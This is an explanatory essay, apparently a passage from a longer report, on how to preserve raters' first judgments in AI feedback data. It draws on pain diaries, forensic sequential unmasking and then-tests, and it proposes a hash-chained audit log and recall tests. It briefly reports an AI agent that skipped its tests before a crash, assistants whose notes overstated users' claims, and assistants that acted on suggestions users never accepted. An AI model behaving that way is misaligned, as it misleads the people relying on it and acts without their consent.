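Researchers can look for these errors later only if the dataset stores enough about each choice. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, each record contains two conversations, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The records don't include who made the choice, when they made it, or any earlier answer.

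Some datasets keep several people's judgments of the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 (three to five annotators per pair). In about 39% of MultiPref pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. A single final label would have hidden that disagreement. But labels from different people can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because that requires successive versions of one person's label.

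PluriHarms allows researchers to follow individual raters. It contains information about 100 raters and the score each gave to each of 150 prompts, 15,000 scores in all. It does not include second scores or earlier versions of a score. PRISM happens to include cases in which the same person rated an identical response more than once, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues found the three scores for "Hi there!". They chose these two datasets because more widely used ones lack the repeated items, alternative wordings or times that their checks require.

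Timestamps can reveal problems that the labels alone would hide. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) used a dataset that recorded when each annotator worked. Agreement was almost perfect (a kappa of 0.98, where 1 is perfect) on tweets that all annotators had labeled within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower when more than a day separated the first label from the last.

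To study hindsight, researchers need to know when each rater gave a rating and when that rater learned the outcome. A rating dated Tuesday could come from before or after the rater heard about a crash on Monday night. If either time is missing, researchers can't tell which ratings were made with knowledge of the outcome.

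## How medicine and forensic science keep the first judgment

A recorded time is useful only if the person made the judgment at that time, and medical researchers couldn't always be sure of this with patient diaries. People remember past pain imperfectly, so many studies ask patients to rate it several times a day instead of summing up the week at their next appointment. Patients who kept these diaries on paper wrote down both the rating and the time, and researchers had to trust both.

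### Diaries filled in late

In *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries*, Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2003) checked when people with chronic pain filled in their diaries. Patients had to rate their pain three times a day, at set times, for 21 days. Some used a paper diary in a binder with a hidden sensor that logged each opening, and others used an electronic diary that time-stamped every entry.

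Patients with paper diaries handed in cards saying they had made 90% of their entries within 15 minutes of the set times. The sensors showed that they had made only 11% on time. Each patient owed 63 entries, so the average patient claimed about 57 punctual entries and made about 7. On 32% of days patients never opened the binder, yet they claimed to have made more than 90% of those days' entries. They must have written at least 18 entries per patient on other days.

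A researcher with only the cards could not have told the late entries from the on-time ones. Patients write the time themselves, so it can be as wrong as the rating next to it. The screen recordings in METR's first trial served the same purpose as the hidden sensors.

Patients with the electronic diary made 94% of their entries on time. The clock may not be the only reason, because the device also had features that encouraged people to keep to the schedule. Invivodata, which supplied electronic diaries for clinical trials, took part in the study and stood to gain from this result. But the paper diaries' poor results didn't depend on how well the company's product worked.

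A pain rating with a false time may still be accurate, since a patient who filled in Tuesday's card on Thursday may have remembered Tuesday quite well. Stone and colleagues measured when people wrote their entries, not how accurate they were. *Evaluation of motor fluctuations in Parkinson's disease* (2024) gives some idea of how late entries affect a diary. It compared paper diaries with an electronic one that accepted only real-time entries. Patients made about as many entries in each, but the electronic diaries covered less time. The researchers concluded that about a quarter of the time covered by the paper diaries had been filled in afterwards.

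Even so, the two diaries gave related estimates of how much of the day patients spent with their symptoms under control. The electronic entries matched a wider range of other questionnaires about symptoms and quality of life, so they may have been more accurate. But a diary that does not accept late entries has gaps wherever the patient was too busy or too ill to respond.

Researchers who use pain diaries treat an entry made on time as the truth about the patient's pain, or at least the best available measure of it. This is reasonable because nobody can judge the pain better than the patient can at that moment. A fingerprint examiner's first opinion doesn't have the same authority, because whether the print came from the suspect doesn't depend on what the examiner thinks.

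### The trace before the suspect

Forensic examiners compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with a reference sample from a suspect. An examiner who has just studied the suspect's clear print may start to see the same ridges in the smudge. This reasoning is circular, because the suspect's print has helped create the resemblance that is used as evidence against the suspect. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Dror (2025) notes in *Biased and Biasing* that an official inquiry found circular reasoning had played a role, and that partly for this reason the FBI's laboratory began to put more emphasis on examining the trace first.

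*Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter by Dan Krane and colleagues, proposed this order for DNA analysis. Examiners had to document the trace before they saw the reference sample. Afterwards they could change their analysis as often as they liked, provided they recorded the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because a record of a change doesn't prevent bias from causing it. Their version, called linear sequential unmasking, works as follows:

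1. The examiner studies the trace without the reference sample and documents what it shows.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in that analysis.
3. The examiner sees the reference sample and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within set limits, and records each change.

A laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a share of the whole analysis, or let examiners add to their analysis but not delete anything. The additions-only rule seems weak because it would still let an examiner "find" the suspect's ridges in the smudge.

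A laboratory could also make its rules for changes depend on the examiner's confidence. Suppose an examiner marks twelve details in a smudged print, nine as certain and three as doubtful, and wants to remove one after seeing the suspect's print. If that detail was marked doubtful, a short explanation may be enough. If it was marked certain, the laboratory could forbid the change or ask a second examiner to review it without knowing about the suspect's print.

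Recording confidence early also lets a laboratory count how often examiners reverse judgments they had been sure of. If an examiner has doubts about most of a trace, the laboratory learns this before anyone has looked at the suspect's sample. Dror and colleagues suggest that several examiners should then assess the trace independently and reach a consensus before they see that sample.

These rules treat the first analysis as a safeguard. Examiners may correct it if it is wrong, but they have to justify any correction they make after seeing the suspect's sample.

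In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version that applies to forensic decisions in general. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains that experts should receive only information relevant to their task and begin with the evidence itself. They should then see the rest in an order that favors whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, should start by examining the body. Dror recommends that detectives watch camera footage before they read eyewitness statements. The criteria can conflict when, for instance, a suspect's fingerprint is both highly relevant and highly biasing, so someone has to decide which matters more.

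Some biases remain whatever order examiners see the information in. The words of a threatening letter can influence a handwriting examiner, who can't study the writing without seeing them. Examiners may also expect a match because most of their earlier cases ended in one, or feel pressure from the organization they work for. Dror and colleagues treat these as separate sources of bias. To keep irrelevant details of the case from examiners, they recommend a case manager who knows the whole story and passes on only what the examiner needs.

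### Does the procedure reduce errors?

The evidence that context changes forensic decisions is stronger than the evidence that this procedure prevents mistakes. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It also describes a fingerprint experiment in which forensic scientists were likely to abandon their own earlier verdict of a match after receiving information that suggested otherwise. This experiment tested professionals, so it avoids some practitioners' objection that researchers have tested untrained students on evidence that takes years to learn to read.

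There is less evidence for limiting revisions. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made a wrong identification had substantially revised the analysis of the trace after seeing the reference print. One case can't establish that the revisions caused the error, or how often similar revisions correct errors. The letter reports no trial that compared error rates with and without the procedure. In a good trial, researchers would use prints of known origin, randomly choose which examiners saw the suspect's print first, and count both false matches and missed ones.

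Strict limits on revision can also cause errors, so a laboratory needs to know how often its examiners' revisions are right before it can choose sensibly between the rules. Suppose examiners want to make 100 revisions after seeing reference samples, and 70 would correct an oversight while 30 would introduce a mistake. Allowing them all leaves 30 mistakes, and allowing none leaves 70. If a second examiner approves 90% of the good revisions and 20% of the bad ones, 7 oversights go uncorrected and 6 new mistakes get through, for a total of 13. These figures are invented, and a ban would look better if fewer of the revisions were good.

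Other critics question whether information should be withheld at all. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent argument that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. There is some truth in this, because a doubtful fingerprint is more likely to be a suspect's if the suspect has confessed, and an examiner who knows about the confession may be right more often.

The trouble is that the court will hear about the confession too. Suppose that before either piece of evidence, the odds that the suspect is guilty are 1 to 100. The fingerprint and the confession each make guilt 10 times as likely relative to innocence, and they are independent. The court should then arrive at even odds:

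$$\frac{1}{100} \times 10 \times 10 = 1$$

Now suppose the examiner lets the confession influence the fingerprint report, so that the print seems to multiply the odds by 100. The court multiplies by 10 again for the confession and arrives at odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of guilt instead of 50%. The examiner's opinion may be more accurate, but the court's is less accurate because it counted the confession twice. A developer who lets a crash influence a rating and also trains on the crash could make the same mistake.

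*Science, evidence, law, and justice* also describes a model of the forensic process by William Thompson, who co-wrote the 2015 letter. In the model, irrelevant information, such as photographs of murder victims, leads an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence. Lowering the standard in this way can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person, and even a small change in the standard can greatly affect accuracy. The model is an answer to critics who want examiners to know everything about a case. It doesn't settle how freely examiners should revise their work after seeing a reference sample, which they need for the comparison.

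### Rating the past again

Some researchers in education and medicine think a later judgment can be better than the first. For example, a manager might rate their listening skills at 7 out of 10 before a training course, then learn from the course how much they had been missing. Afterwards they rate themselves at 7 again, but say they now realize they used to be a 4. The stored ratings show no improvement, while the manager reports a gain of three points.

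The psychologist George Howard and colleagues studied this problem in training research in the late 1970s and called it response shift. Researchers now also use the term for patients. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* lists three forms. People may change their internal standards (recalibration), their values (reprioritization) or their idea of what quality of life means (reconceptualization). Someone who has been seriously ill may call a day good that they would once have called bad.

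Researchers correct for recalibration with a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier state again from their present point of view. They usually do this right after rating their current state, so that they apply the same standard to both. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, patients took a then-test six months after surgery for a type of brain tumor. The research nurse told them to rate their earlier health as they now saw it, and not to try to remember and copy their original answers.

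This gives three ratings, which researchers combine as follows:

$$\underbrace{\text{after} - \text{before}}_{\text{ordinary change}} = \underbrace{(\text{after} - \text{then})}_{\text{adjusted change}} + \underbrace{(\text{then} - \text{before})}_{\text{recalibration}}$$

For the manager, the ordinary change is 7 − 7 = 0. The adjusted change is 7 − 4 = 3, and the recalibration is 4 − 7 = −3. Supporters of the then-test regard the three-point gain as the real effect of the course.

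People sometimes discover that they had misunderstood the scale. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* quotes a participant as saying, "I never knew that I could feel like this". Before treatment, that person could hardly have known what the top of a well-being scale meant. *Response shifting* (2026), which brought together 14 interview studies of patients, found signs of recalibration in ten. Many patients had lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment, and some judged their own lives against those of people in worse health. The researchers in those studies inferred recalibration from what patients said, which is good evidence that standards change but can't show by how many points.

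### New standards or faulty memory?

The formula for recalibration subtracts the original rating from a later rating of the same period. Psychologists measure hindsight bias with the same subtraction, but they call the result an error. The methods differ only in their instructions. Hindsight researchers ask people for their original answer, while the nurse asked the tumor patients to rate their past health afresh. But patients can't rate their health of six months ago without remembering it.

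*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2026), a study of knee ligament surgery, acknowledges this problem. If memory is imperfect, the subtraction gives

$$\text{then} - \text{before} = \text{recalibration} + \text{recall error}$$

The manager's −3 could reflect a new standard, a faulty memory or both. Perhaps the manager has forgotten how well they used to listen, assumes that the course must have helped, and works backward from 7 to 4. In that case, the then-test would show a three-point gain even if the course had taught them nothing. Someone who has given up several weekends for a course also has a motive to remember needing it.

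*Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life*, a study of breast cancer patients, randomized whether patients rated their present or past quality of life first. Earlier work had found that the order made little difference. This is reassuring about the questionnaire, but people with poor memories could misremember the past equally in either order.

The same patients rated their starting point again at the end of their first hospital stay and three months later. Repeating a then-test is a useful check because the starting point itself can't change. If the average answer drifts, either the patients' standards or their memories must have changed between the two ratings, though the drift alone can't show which.

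The knee surgery researchers counted a shift as meaningful only if it covered at least 10% of the scale. A cutoff like this removes small, random memory errors. It would not remove the manager's three points, whatever caused them. A patient who had completely forgotten their earlier condition could also easily be off by more than 10%.

*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* went further and adjusted the then-test itself for recall bias. The study, by its own account the first to do so, tested older hospital patients and concluded that recall bias probably affects their accounts of the past. But the knee surgery study, published in 2026, reports that there is still no valid method for separating recalibration from recall error. Part of the difficulty is that remembering a number is different from remembering a state. A patient may forget having circled 6 but remember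 the pain vividly, or remember the 6 and little else. Correcting errors in the remembered number therefore may not correct errors in the remembered pain.

A cleaner test would keep memory out of the comparison. The manager could read a written account of how someone else listened in a meeting, and rate it both before and after the course. If the rating falls from 7 to 6, their standard has probably become stricter by about a point, and the other two points of their −3 need another explanation. The researchers would need a comparison group that took no course, because ratings vary anyway. They would also have to assume that people apply the same standard to themselves as to others, which may not be true.

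*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* studied the thinking behind people's then-test answers, and its title is a fair summary. A then-test may avoid the error from a changed standard, but it introduces error from memory. Which error is larger depends on the case. After a course that teaches people what good listening is, their standards may have changed a lot, while they only have to remember back a week. After a year of treatment, the memory error could easily be larger.

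It is sensible to keep both the first rating and the retrospective one. Some researchers collect only the retrospective rating, which saves time and spares patients a questionnaire when they are ill. They can still calculate the adjusted change, but they can't find out how far the person's account of the past has moved. The manager's original 7 may be a poor measure of how well they listened, but it is still the best evidence of what they believed before the course. Developers who ask what a rater thought of an AI's answer likewise want to know what the rater believed at the time.

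## An audit log and recall tests for AI feedback

A developer who wants to find out what a rater believed before a patch crashed needs a record that nobody can change after the crash. Patient diaries became more trustworthy when a device recorded the time of each entry, and forensic examiners can revise a first analysis without deleting it. A log for AI feedback can use both practices if the software adds each judgment with its time and nobody can edit or remove earlier entries.

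### What to record

The table shows what the log might hold for the patch that a rater first gave a 60% chance of being sound.

| Field | Example entry | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Material displayed | Full text of the patch and everything else on the screen | Swapped responses, or false memories of what the patch contained |
| Locked first rating | 60%, Monday 10:02 | Hindsight bias in a later recollection |
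| Confidence | 3 out of 5 | Weak preferences mistaken for firm ones |
| Reason | "Error handling looks complete", Monday 10:03 | Reasons that the rater thought of only after the crash |
| AI help | Assistant's warning about missing tests, displayed Monday 10:05, no reply from the rater | AI ideas that the rater later claims, or seems to have accepted |
| Outcome revealed | Rater opened the crash report, Tuesday 15:40 | Ratings that look independent of the outcome but are not |
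| Later ratings | 45%, the following Monday, "found an unhandled error" | A change of mind that replaces the original judgment |

The log should contain a copy of the patch, because a link may later lead to a different version. For a comparison, it should also record which response was on the left. If the rater later insists they clicked the left one, the reviewer can check whether the responses have switched sides.

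The software should save the first rating before it displays test results, other people's opinions or an assistant's suggestions. Raters sometimes press the wrong key, so they need a way to correct a rating. The correction should be a new entry marked as a slip, with the original still visible beside it.

A rater's confidence is separate from the rating. A rater can be quite sure that a patch has a 60% chance of working, or can enter 60% with little idea of its chances. For comparisons, the form should have a question about how strongly the rater prefers the chosen response. Wu's experiment on swapped AI responses did not include one.

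A reason written on Monday can't have been influenced by a crash on Tuesday, but it may still be a rationalization. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, shoppers gave wrong reasons for choosing stockings moments after choosing them. The log can show when a rater first recorded a reason, but not whether that reason caused the rating.

The log needs to record when the rater learned of the crash, which may be hours or weeks after it happened. The software can record when it displayed the report, but not whether a colleague told the rater about the crash. Each later rating should therefore come with a question such as "Do you know how this patch turned out?"

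### What timestamps and hash chains prove

If the server received a rating at 10:02 on Monday and first displayed the crash report on Tuesday, the report did not influence the rating. This conclusion holds only if the server sets the timestamps and the log contains both events.

A hash chain makes later tampering visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data gives a different code. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

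$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash and $H$ is the function that calculates the hash. If someone changes Monday's 60% to 45%, the stored hashes from Monday onward no longer match those recalculated from the log.

An administrator who controls the whole log could change the rating and recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, the developer can send the latest hash to an outside auditor each day. The auditor doesn't need to see any ratings, but can later check that the log still produces that hash. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use hashes to audit tests of search systems, and note that the hashes catch accidental mismatches but don't protect against a deliberate attack.

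Even a perfect chain proves only what order the entries were made in and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that the rater read the patch, gave an honest answer or was unaware of the crash.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest two cautious rules for when timing is unclear. If two events have the same timestamp, an auditor should treat one as earlier only if other records prove it. For example, if a rating and a crash are both dated "Tuesday", the auditor should assume the rating may have come after the crash. Anything compiled from several records should take the time of the latest one, so a summary of Monday's ratings that also draws on Tuesday's crash report should be dated Tuesday.

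### A recall test with a control group

With first ratings in the log, a developer can measure hindsight bias directly:

1. Raters judge patches, and the software locks their ratings.
2. When the results are in, the developer shows them to a randomly chosen half of the raters.
3. Some days later, all the raters try to reproduce their first ratings, without seeing them, and earn a bonus for accuracy.
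4. The developer compares the errors of the two groups.

For each rater $i$, the recall error toward the outcome is

$$d_i = s_i \times (\text{recalled}_i - \text{original}_i)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the patch worked and −1 if it failed. A rater who gave a failed patch 60% and recalls 45% has an error of 15 points toward the outcome. The estimate of hindsight bias is the difference between the two group averages:

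$$\hat{\Delta} = \bar{d}_{\text{shown}} - \bar{d}_{\text{not shown}}$$

The real outcome determines the sign in both groups, including the group that never saw it. This removes the part of the error that comes from ordinary forgetting. In the earlier example, forgetting accounted for 5 of the 15 points, so the estimate is 10. Using points also avoids the problem that the relative shift has when original ratings are close to the outcome.

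Suppose each group has 200 raters and the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{200} + \frac{20^2}{200}} = 2 \text{ points}$$

At the usual 5% significance level, the developer would report a bias if the estimate was more than about 3.9 points from zero. This would happen about 85% of the time if the true shift were 6 points, but only about half the time if it were 4 points. Detecting a 3-point shift 85% of the time would require 800 raters per group.

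Few teams have 400 raters, but each rater can recall several ratings. One person's errors tend to be similar, so extra answers from the same rater add less information than answers from new raters would. For example, 20 raters recalling 10 ratings each give 200 answers. If the correlation between one rater's errors is 0.2, those answers are equivalent to about 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 71 independent ones. With two such groups, the standard error rises to 3.3 points, and the test would detect a 6-point shift only about 43% of the time.

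A small team can do better by showing each rater the results of a random half of their patches, so that raters serve as their own controls. But what raters learn from some results may affect their memory of other ratings, as Gross and colleagues found with estimates of quantities. The two halves would then look more alike, and the test would underestimate the bias.

Raters in the control group may also hear about a crash from someone else. The developer should still count them in that group, because moving them would undo the random assignment. Their knowledge makes the estimate too small, so it helps to report how many knew.

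The developer should report how many ratings each group reproduced exactly, as well as the average error, because the same average could come from a small shift in everyone's memory or a large shift in a few people's.

### Fresh raters, hidden repeats and planted swaps

A recall test shows whether memories have changed, but a developer may also want to know whether learning the outcome changes the judgments themselves. The simplest way to find out is to recruit raters who have never seen the patches, tell a random half of them how the patches turned out, and ask everyone to judge the decision to go live. If the crash revealed that the AI had skipped its tests, both groups should learn this, so that they differ only in knowing the result and any gap in their ratings is outcome bias.

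To test hindsight bias in people who have no earlier judgment to remember, researchers can ask raters who know about the crash how likely the patch would have seemed to work without that knowledge. For preferences between two patches, suppose that 40% of 200 uninformed raters prefer patch A, compared with 60% of 200 raters who know that A worked and B crashed. The standard error of this difference is about 5 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance.

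In a hidden-repeat test, each rater judges the same pair of responses on Monday, Thursday and the following Sunday, with the repeats mixed into ordinary work. Between the second and third ratings, half the raters learn which response succeeded. The changes from Monday to Thursday show how unstable the ratings are before anyone learns the outcome, and the raters who never learn it show how much instability to expect by Sunday. Since many preferences change within days anyway, the useful measure is how much more often informed raters switch toward the successful response than uninformed ones.

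Hidden repeats measure changes in judgment, so the developer also needs to ask raters to recall their earlier ratings to test memory. These questions should come after the last repeat, since asking for an earlier rating reveals that the item is a repeat. But a new rating may influence how a rater remembers the old one, so the main recall test should use items that raters have judged only once.

The fourth test shows raters the wrong response as their choice, as Wu did, and records whether they object. Raters should agree beforehand to a study in which some pages contain deliberate errors. Knowing this will make them more watchful, so they will probably catch more swaps than they would in ordinary work. The test also needs correct pages, to count how often raters object when nothing is wrong.

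Afterwards, the developer should show the raters which pages were false and let them withdraw their data. A planted swap must never change a stored label. Because a swap can change what people choose later, the developer should keep raters' later judgments of a swapped pair out of the training data, even after the debriefing.

### Existing studies that come close

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) kept two ratings from each expert in a test of an AI judge for teaching videos. Twelve experts first rated 12 videos on 10 qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw each AI score with the reasons for it, marked how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale.

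The first ratings let the researchers see how the AI affected the experts. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. However, the researcher who set the reference answers had read the AI's comments, so this improvement is probably overstated. Measured against several versions of the experts' own blind consensus, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so practice may also explain some of the gain.

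The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI scores that were about right. Dong and colleagues note that experts often recognized a bad score without changing their own rating. An expert whose first rating was right should keep that rating when the AI is wrong, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

The researchers could turn this design into a recall test by hiding the first ratings and asking the experts to reproduce them, with a control group that never sees the AI's scores. The planted errors would be especially useful because a better understanding of the video could not explain a shift in the experts' memories toward a wrong score.

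In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots, and two analysts then studied the evaluators' comments. To avoid hindsight bias, the analysts rated the answers themselves before they read any comments. The study did not measure whether this worked. The analysts had also prepared the questions, and those in the last round asked about things that don't exist, such as an invented UNESCO charter, so they knew where the traps were before they rated any answers. A log should record this kind of prior knowledge, because raters can have it even before their first rating.

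Zhou and colleagues audited a form of hindsight in search systems that rank results partly by what happened in earlier searches. When researchers test how such a system would have performed on a past date, they may restore the documents from that date but leave records of later searches in its memory. Zhou and colleagues ran the same queries with and without these later records. Across 12 combinations of dataset, search method and query order, the later records raised the share of relevant items found by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points.

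The type of memory they tested gave worse results than no memory, but the extra, later records made that harm look a third to a half smaller. Their audit therefore lists the memory entries behind each result and rejects the whole run if any entry is later than the query, however good the score.

A developer could use a similar replay to test whether an AI agent should have foreseen a crash. The developer would give the agent the code, files and memory it had on Monday morning and see whether it flagged the problem. The model must also be Monday's version, since the audit doesn't cover what a model learned in training. A rater's memory can't be reset to Monday, so the only equivalent for people is a rating they gave at the time.

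It is unclear whether anyone has published a study in which people rate AI outputs, later try to recall their ratings, and have their answers checked against the record. Dong and colleagues kept both ratings but did not ask for recollections. In Liang and colleagues' study, buyers rated a chatbot before and after learning the outcome, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters judged the same pairs twice, but neither study asked people to recall their first judgments. Sawa and colleagues did compare recollections with records, but for decisions in games.

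### Which rating to use

When developers keep several ratings of the same patch, the right one to train on depends on what they want to know.

| Purpose | Rating to use |
|---|---|
| Find out how well people can judge patches in advance | Locked first rating |
| Train a model to write patches that work | The outcome itself |
| Train a model on people's considered preferences | Latest rating given before the outcome, with any AI help noted |
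| Judge whether the AI acted reasonably | Ratings from people who do not know the outcome but have all the facts the AI had |
| Find out how satisfied users were in the end | Rating given after the outcome |
| Measure hindsight bias | First rating and recalled rating |

Averaging the ratings would be a mistake. A first rating of 60% and a later one of 45% average to 52.5%, which is neither what the rater thought before the crash nor what the rater thinks now. A recalled rating is useful only for studying memory, so there is no reason to train on one if the log contains the original.

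A revised rating is also sometimes a better record of the rater's preference than the first. For example, a rater might spot a bug an hour later, before anyone runs the patch, and correct the rating without knowing the outcome. The log lets the developer use the revised rating and still see when and why it changed.

### Recovering what older data lost

Many older datasets contain only a final rating. The original rating may survive in a database backup, an earlier export of the training file or a message in which the rater discussed the patch. If no copy exists, asking the rater to remember it would introduce the error the developer is trying to remove.

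Fresh raters can help estimate how far a whole batch of ratings has shifted. Suppose the stored ratings of 300 failed patches average 47%. Fresh raters who don't know the results give the same patches 58% on average, and fresh raters who do know give them 50%. Knowing the outcome therefore lowers the fresh raters' estimates by 8 points. The stored ratings are 11 points below the uninformed ones, and the other 3 points may come from differences between the old and new raters or from a stronger bias in the old ones.

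If the old raters were biased to the same degree, the developer could reasonably conclude that the original ratings averaged around 55%. This correction doesn't apply to individual ratings, because one rater may have shifted by 25 points and another not at all. It can still help the developer decide which patches to check. If a rating above 50% counts as approval, adding 8 points would change the label only for patches with stored ratings between about 42% and 50%. Sending those to new raters costs much less than repeating the whole batch.

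If the developer knows when each crash became public, timestamps can narrow the search further, because ratings saved before that time can't reflect the crash. But if a dataset records only which response the rater preferred, with no scores or times, as HH-RLHF does, the developer can't tell which labels came after an outcome. The developer can replace the old labels with new ratings, but can't learn from them what the original raters thought.

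### Objections to keeping a log

Raters may stick to a first rating because they have already committed to it. In Dong and colleagues' study, the experts changed only 17% of their ratings where the AI's score was about right. This might be anchoring, but many of those ratings may have needed no change. A developer can hide the first rating when people judge an item again. To test whether committing to a first rating makes the final one less accurate, the developer could skip the first rating for a random half of the items and compare the two halves.

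Asking for reasons may also change a judgment. A rater who likes a response for its tone may switch to another that is easier to defend in writing. Saving the rating before the comment box appears protects the first rating but not later ones. Developers could ask for reasons on a random quarter of the items and check whether later ratings of those items differ from later ratings of the others. This would also save raters time.

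A more serious objection is that the log monitors workers, recording how fast they work, how often they change their minds and how well they remember. If managers use it to punish inconsistency, raters will learn never to revise a rating, and the log will lose some of its most useful entries. Developers can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes, giving managers only group results and promising not to use recall tests to assess performance. They should keep the names in a separate file so that they can delete a person's details without breaking the chain. Even with these protections, the log can cause harm, because a detailed work history can identify someone without a name.

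First judgments can also be wrong, and a permanent record may give them too much authority. One of Dong and colleagues' videos put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and the AI caught the mistake. A developer who trained a model on those first ratings would have taught it the error. Locking a rating preserves what the rater thought, but the developer can still train on a better one.

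### When an AI summarizes the record

Reviewers with thousands of log entries may ask an AI to summarize them, which is another way a judgment can change. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as personal assistants that write notes for later conversations. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a questionable claim in one chat, and the assistant then answered related questions in a new chat where it could see only its notes.

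In 38.8% of runs, the assistant's notes gave the claim more authority than the user gave it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled preference or a fact. In 25.0%, the notes left out who made the claim. A summary of a rating log could similarly turn "the error handling looks thin, but I'm not sure" into "the error handling is inadequate". Someone who read only the summary would think the rater had been confident before the crash.

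The notes seemed to affect later answers. The assistants relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when they had saved it and 35.6% when they had not. Assistants chose which claims to save, so the difference may partly reflect how convincing the claims were. Between runs of the same task, however, the difference was still 28.4 percentage points. The newest models relied on the claims less often overall, but their rate was still more than twice as high when they had saved the claim.

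Asking for a correction to the saved note worked better than taking back the claim in the chat. Taking back the claim lowered one assistant program's failure rate on related questions from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking for a corrected note lowered it to 30.3%. Mao and colleagues tested these corrections with a single model, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

AI assistants can also mistake silence for agreement. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), assistants suggested a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches, and got no reply from the user, but often acted on the suggestion later anyway. Giving one assistant fuller notes about its own suggestions raised the rate of this error from 26% to 53%. Adding whether the user had accepted each suggestion helped several models, but they still made many errors.

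In a rating log, an assistant's warning about missing tests could likewise be mistaken for the rater's opinion. The field for AI help should therefore record whether the rater agreed, disagreed or did not reply. Both studies tested personal assistants, so they don't show how often summaries of rating logs contain such errors. The safe practice is to save each AI summary as a new entry, name the model that wrote it and link every statement to the original rating.

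### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act would not produce a log like this one. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. It requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where the logs must name the people who verified a match. It doesn't require a record of what those people thought before they saw the match, or of whether they later changed their minds.

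Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Six months may be too short for studying memory, since Fischhoff and Beyth tested some people's recall half a year after the events. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

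None of these duties applies yet. An amendment published in 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment did not reword the articles on logging and deployers' duties, but it allows the European Commission to limit some requirements for products, including logging requirements, where other EU law protects people at least as well. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and reports that most of the technical standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished.

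Some advisers recommend keeping more records than the law specifies. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organizational chart does not prove human oversight, and that deployers need a named reviewer and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A deployer could follow this advice and still save only the reviewer's final decision. The logs the Act requires cover how a system functions, so they may not include ratings that a developer collects to train a model. For now, it is mostly up to the developer whether to keep a rater's first judgment.
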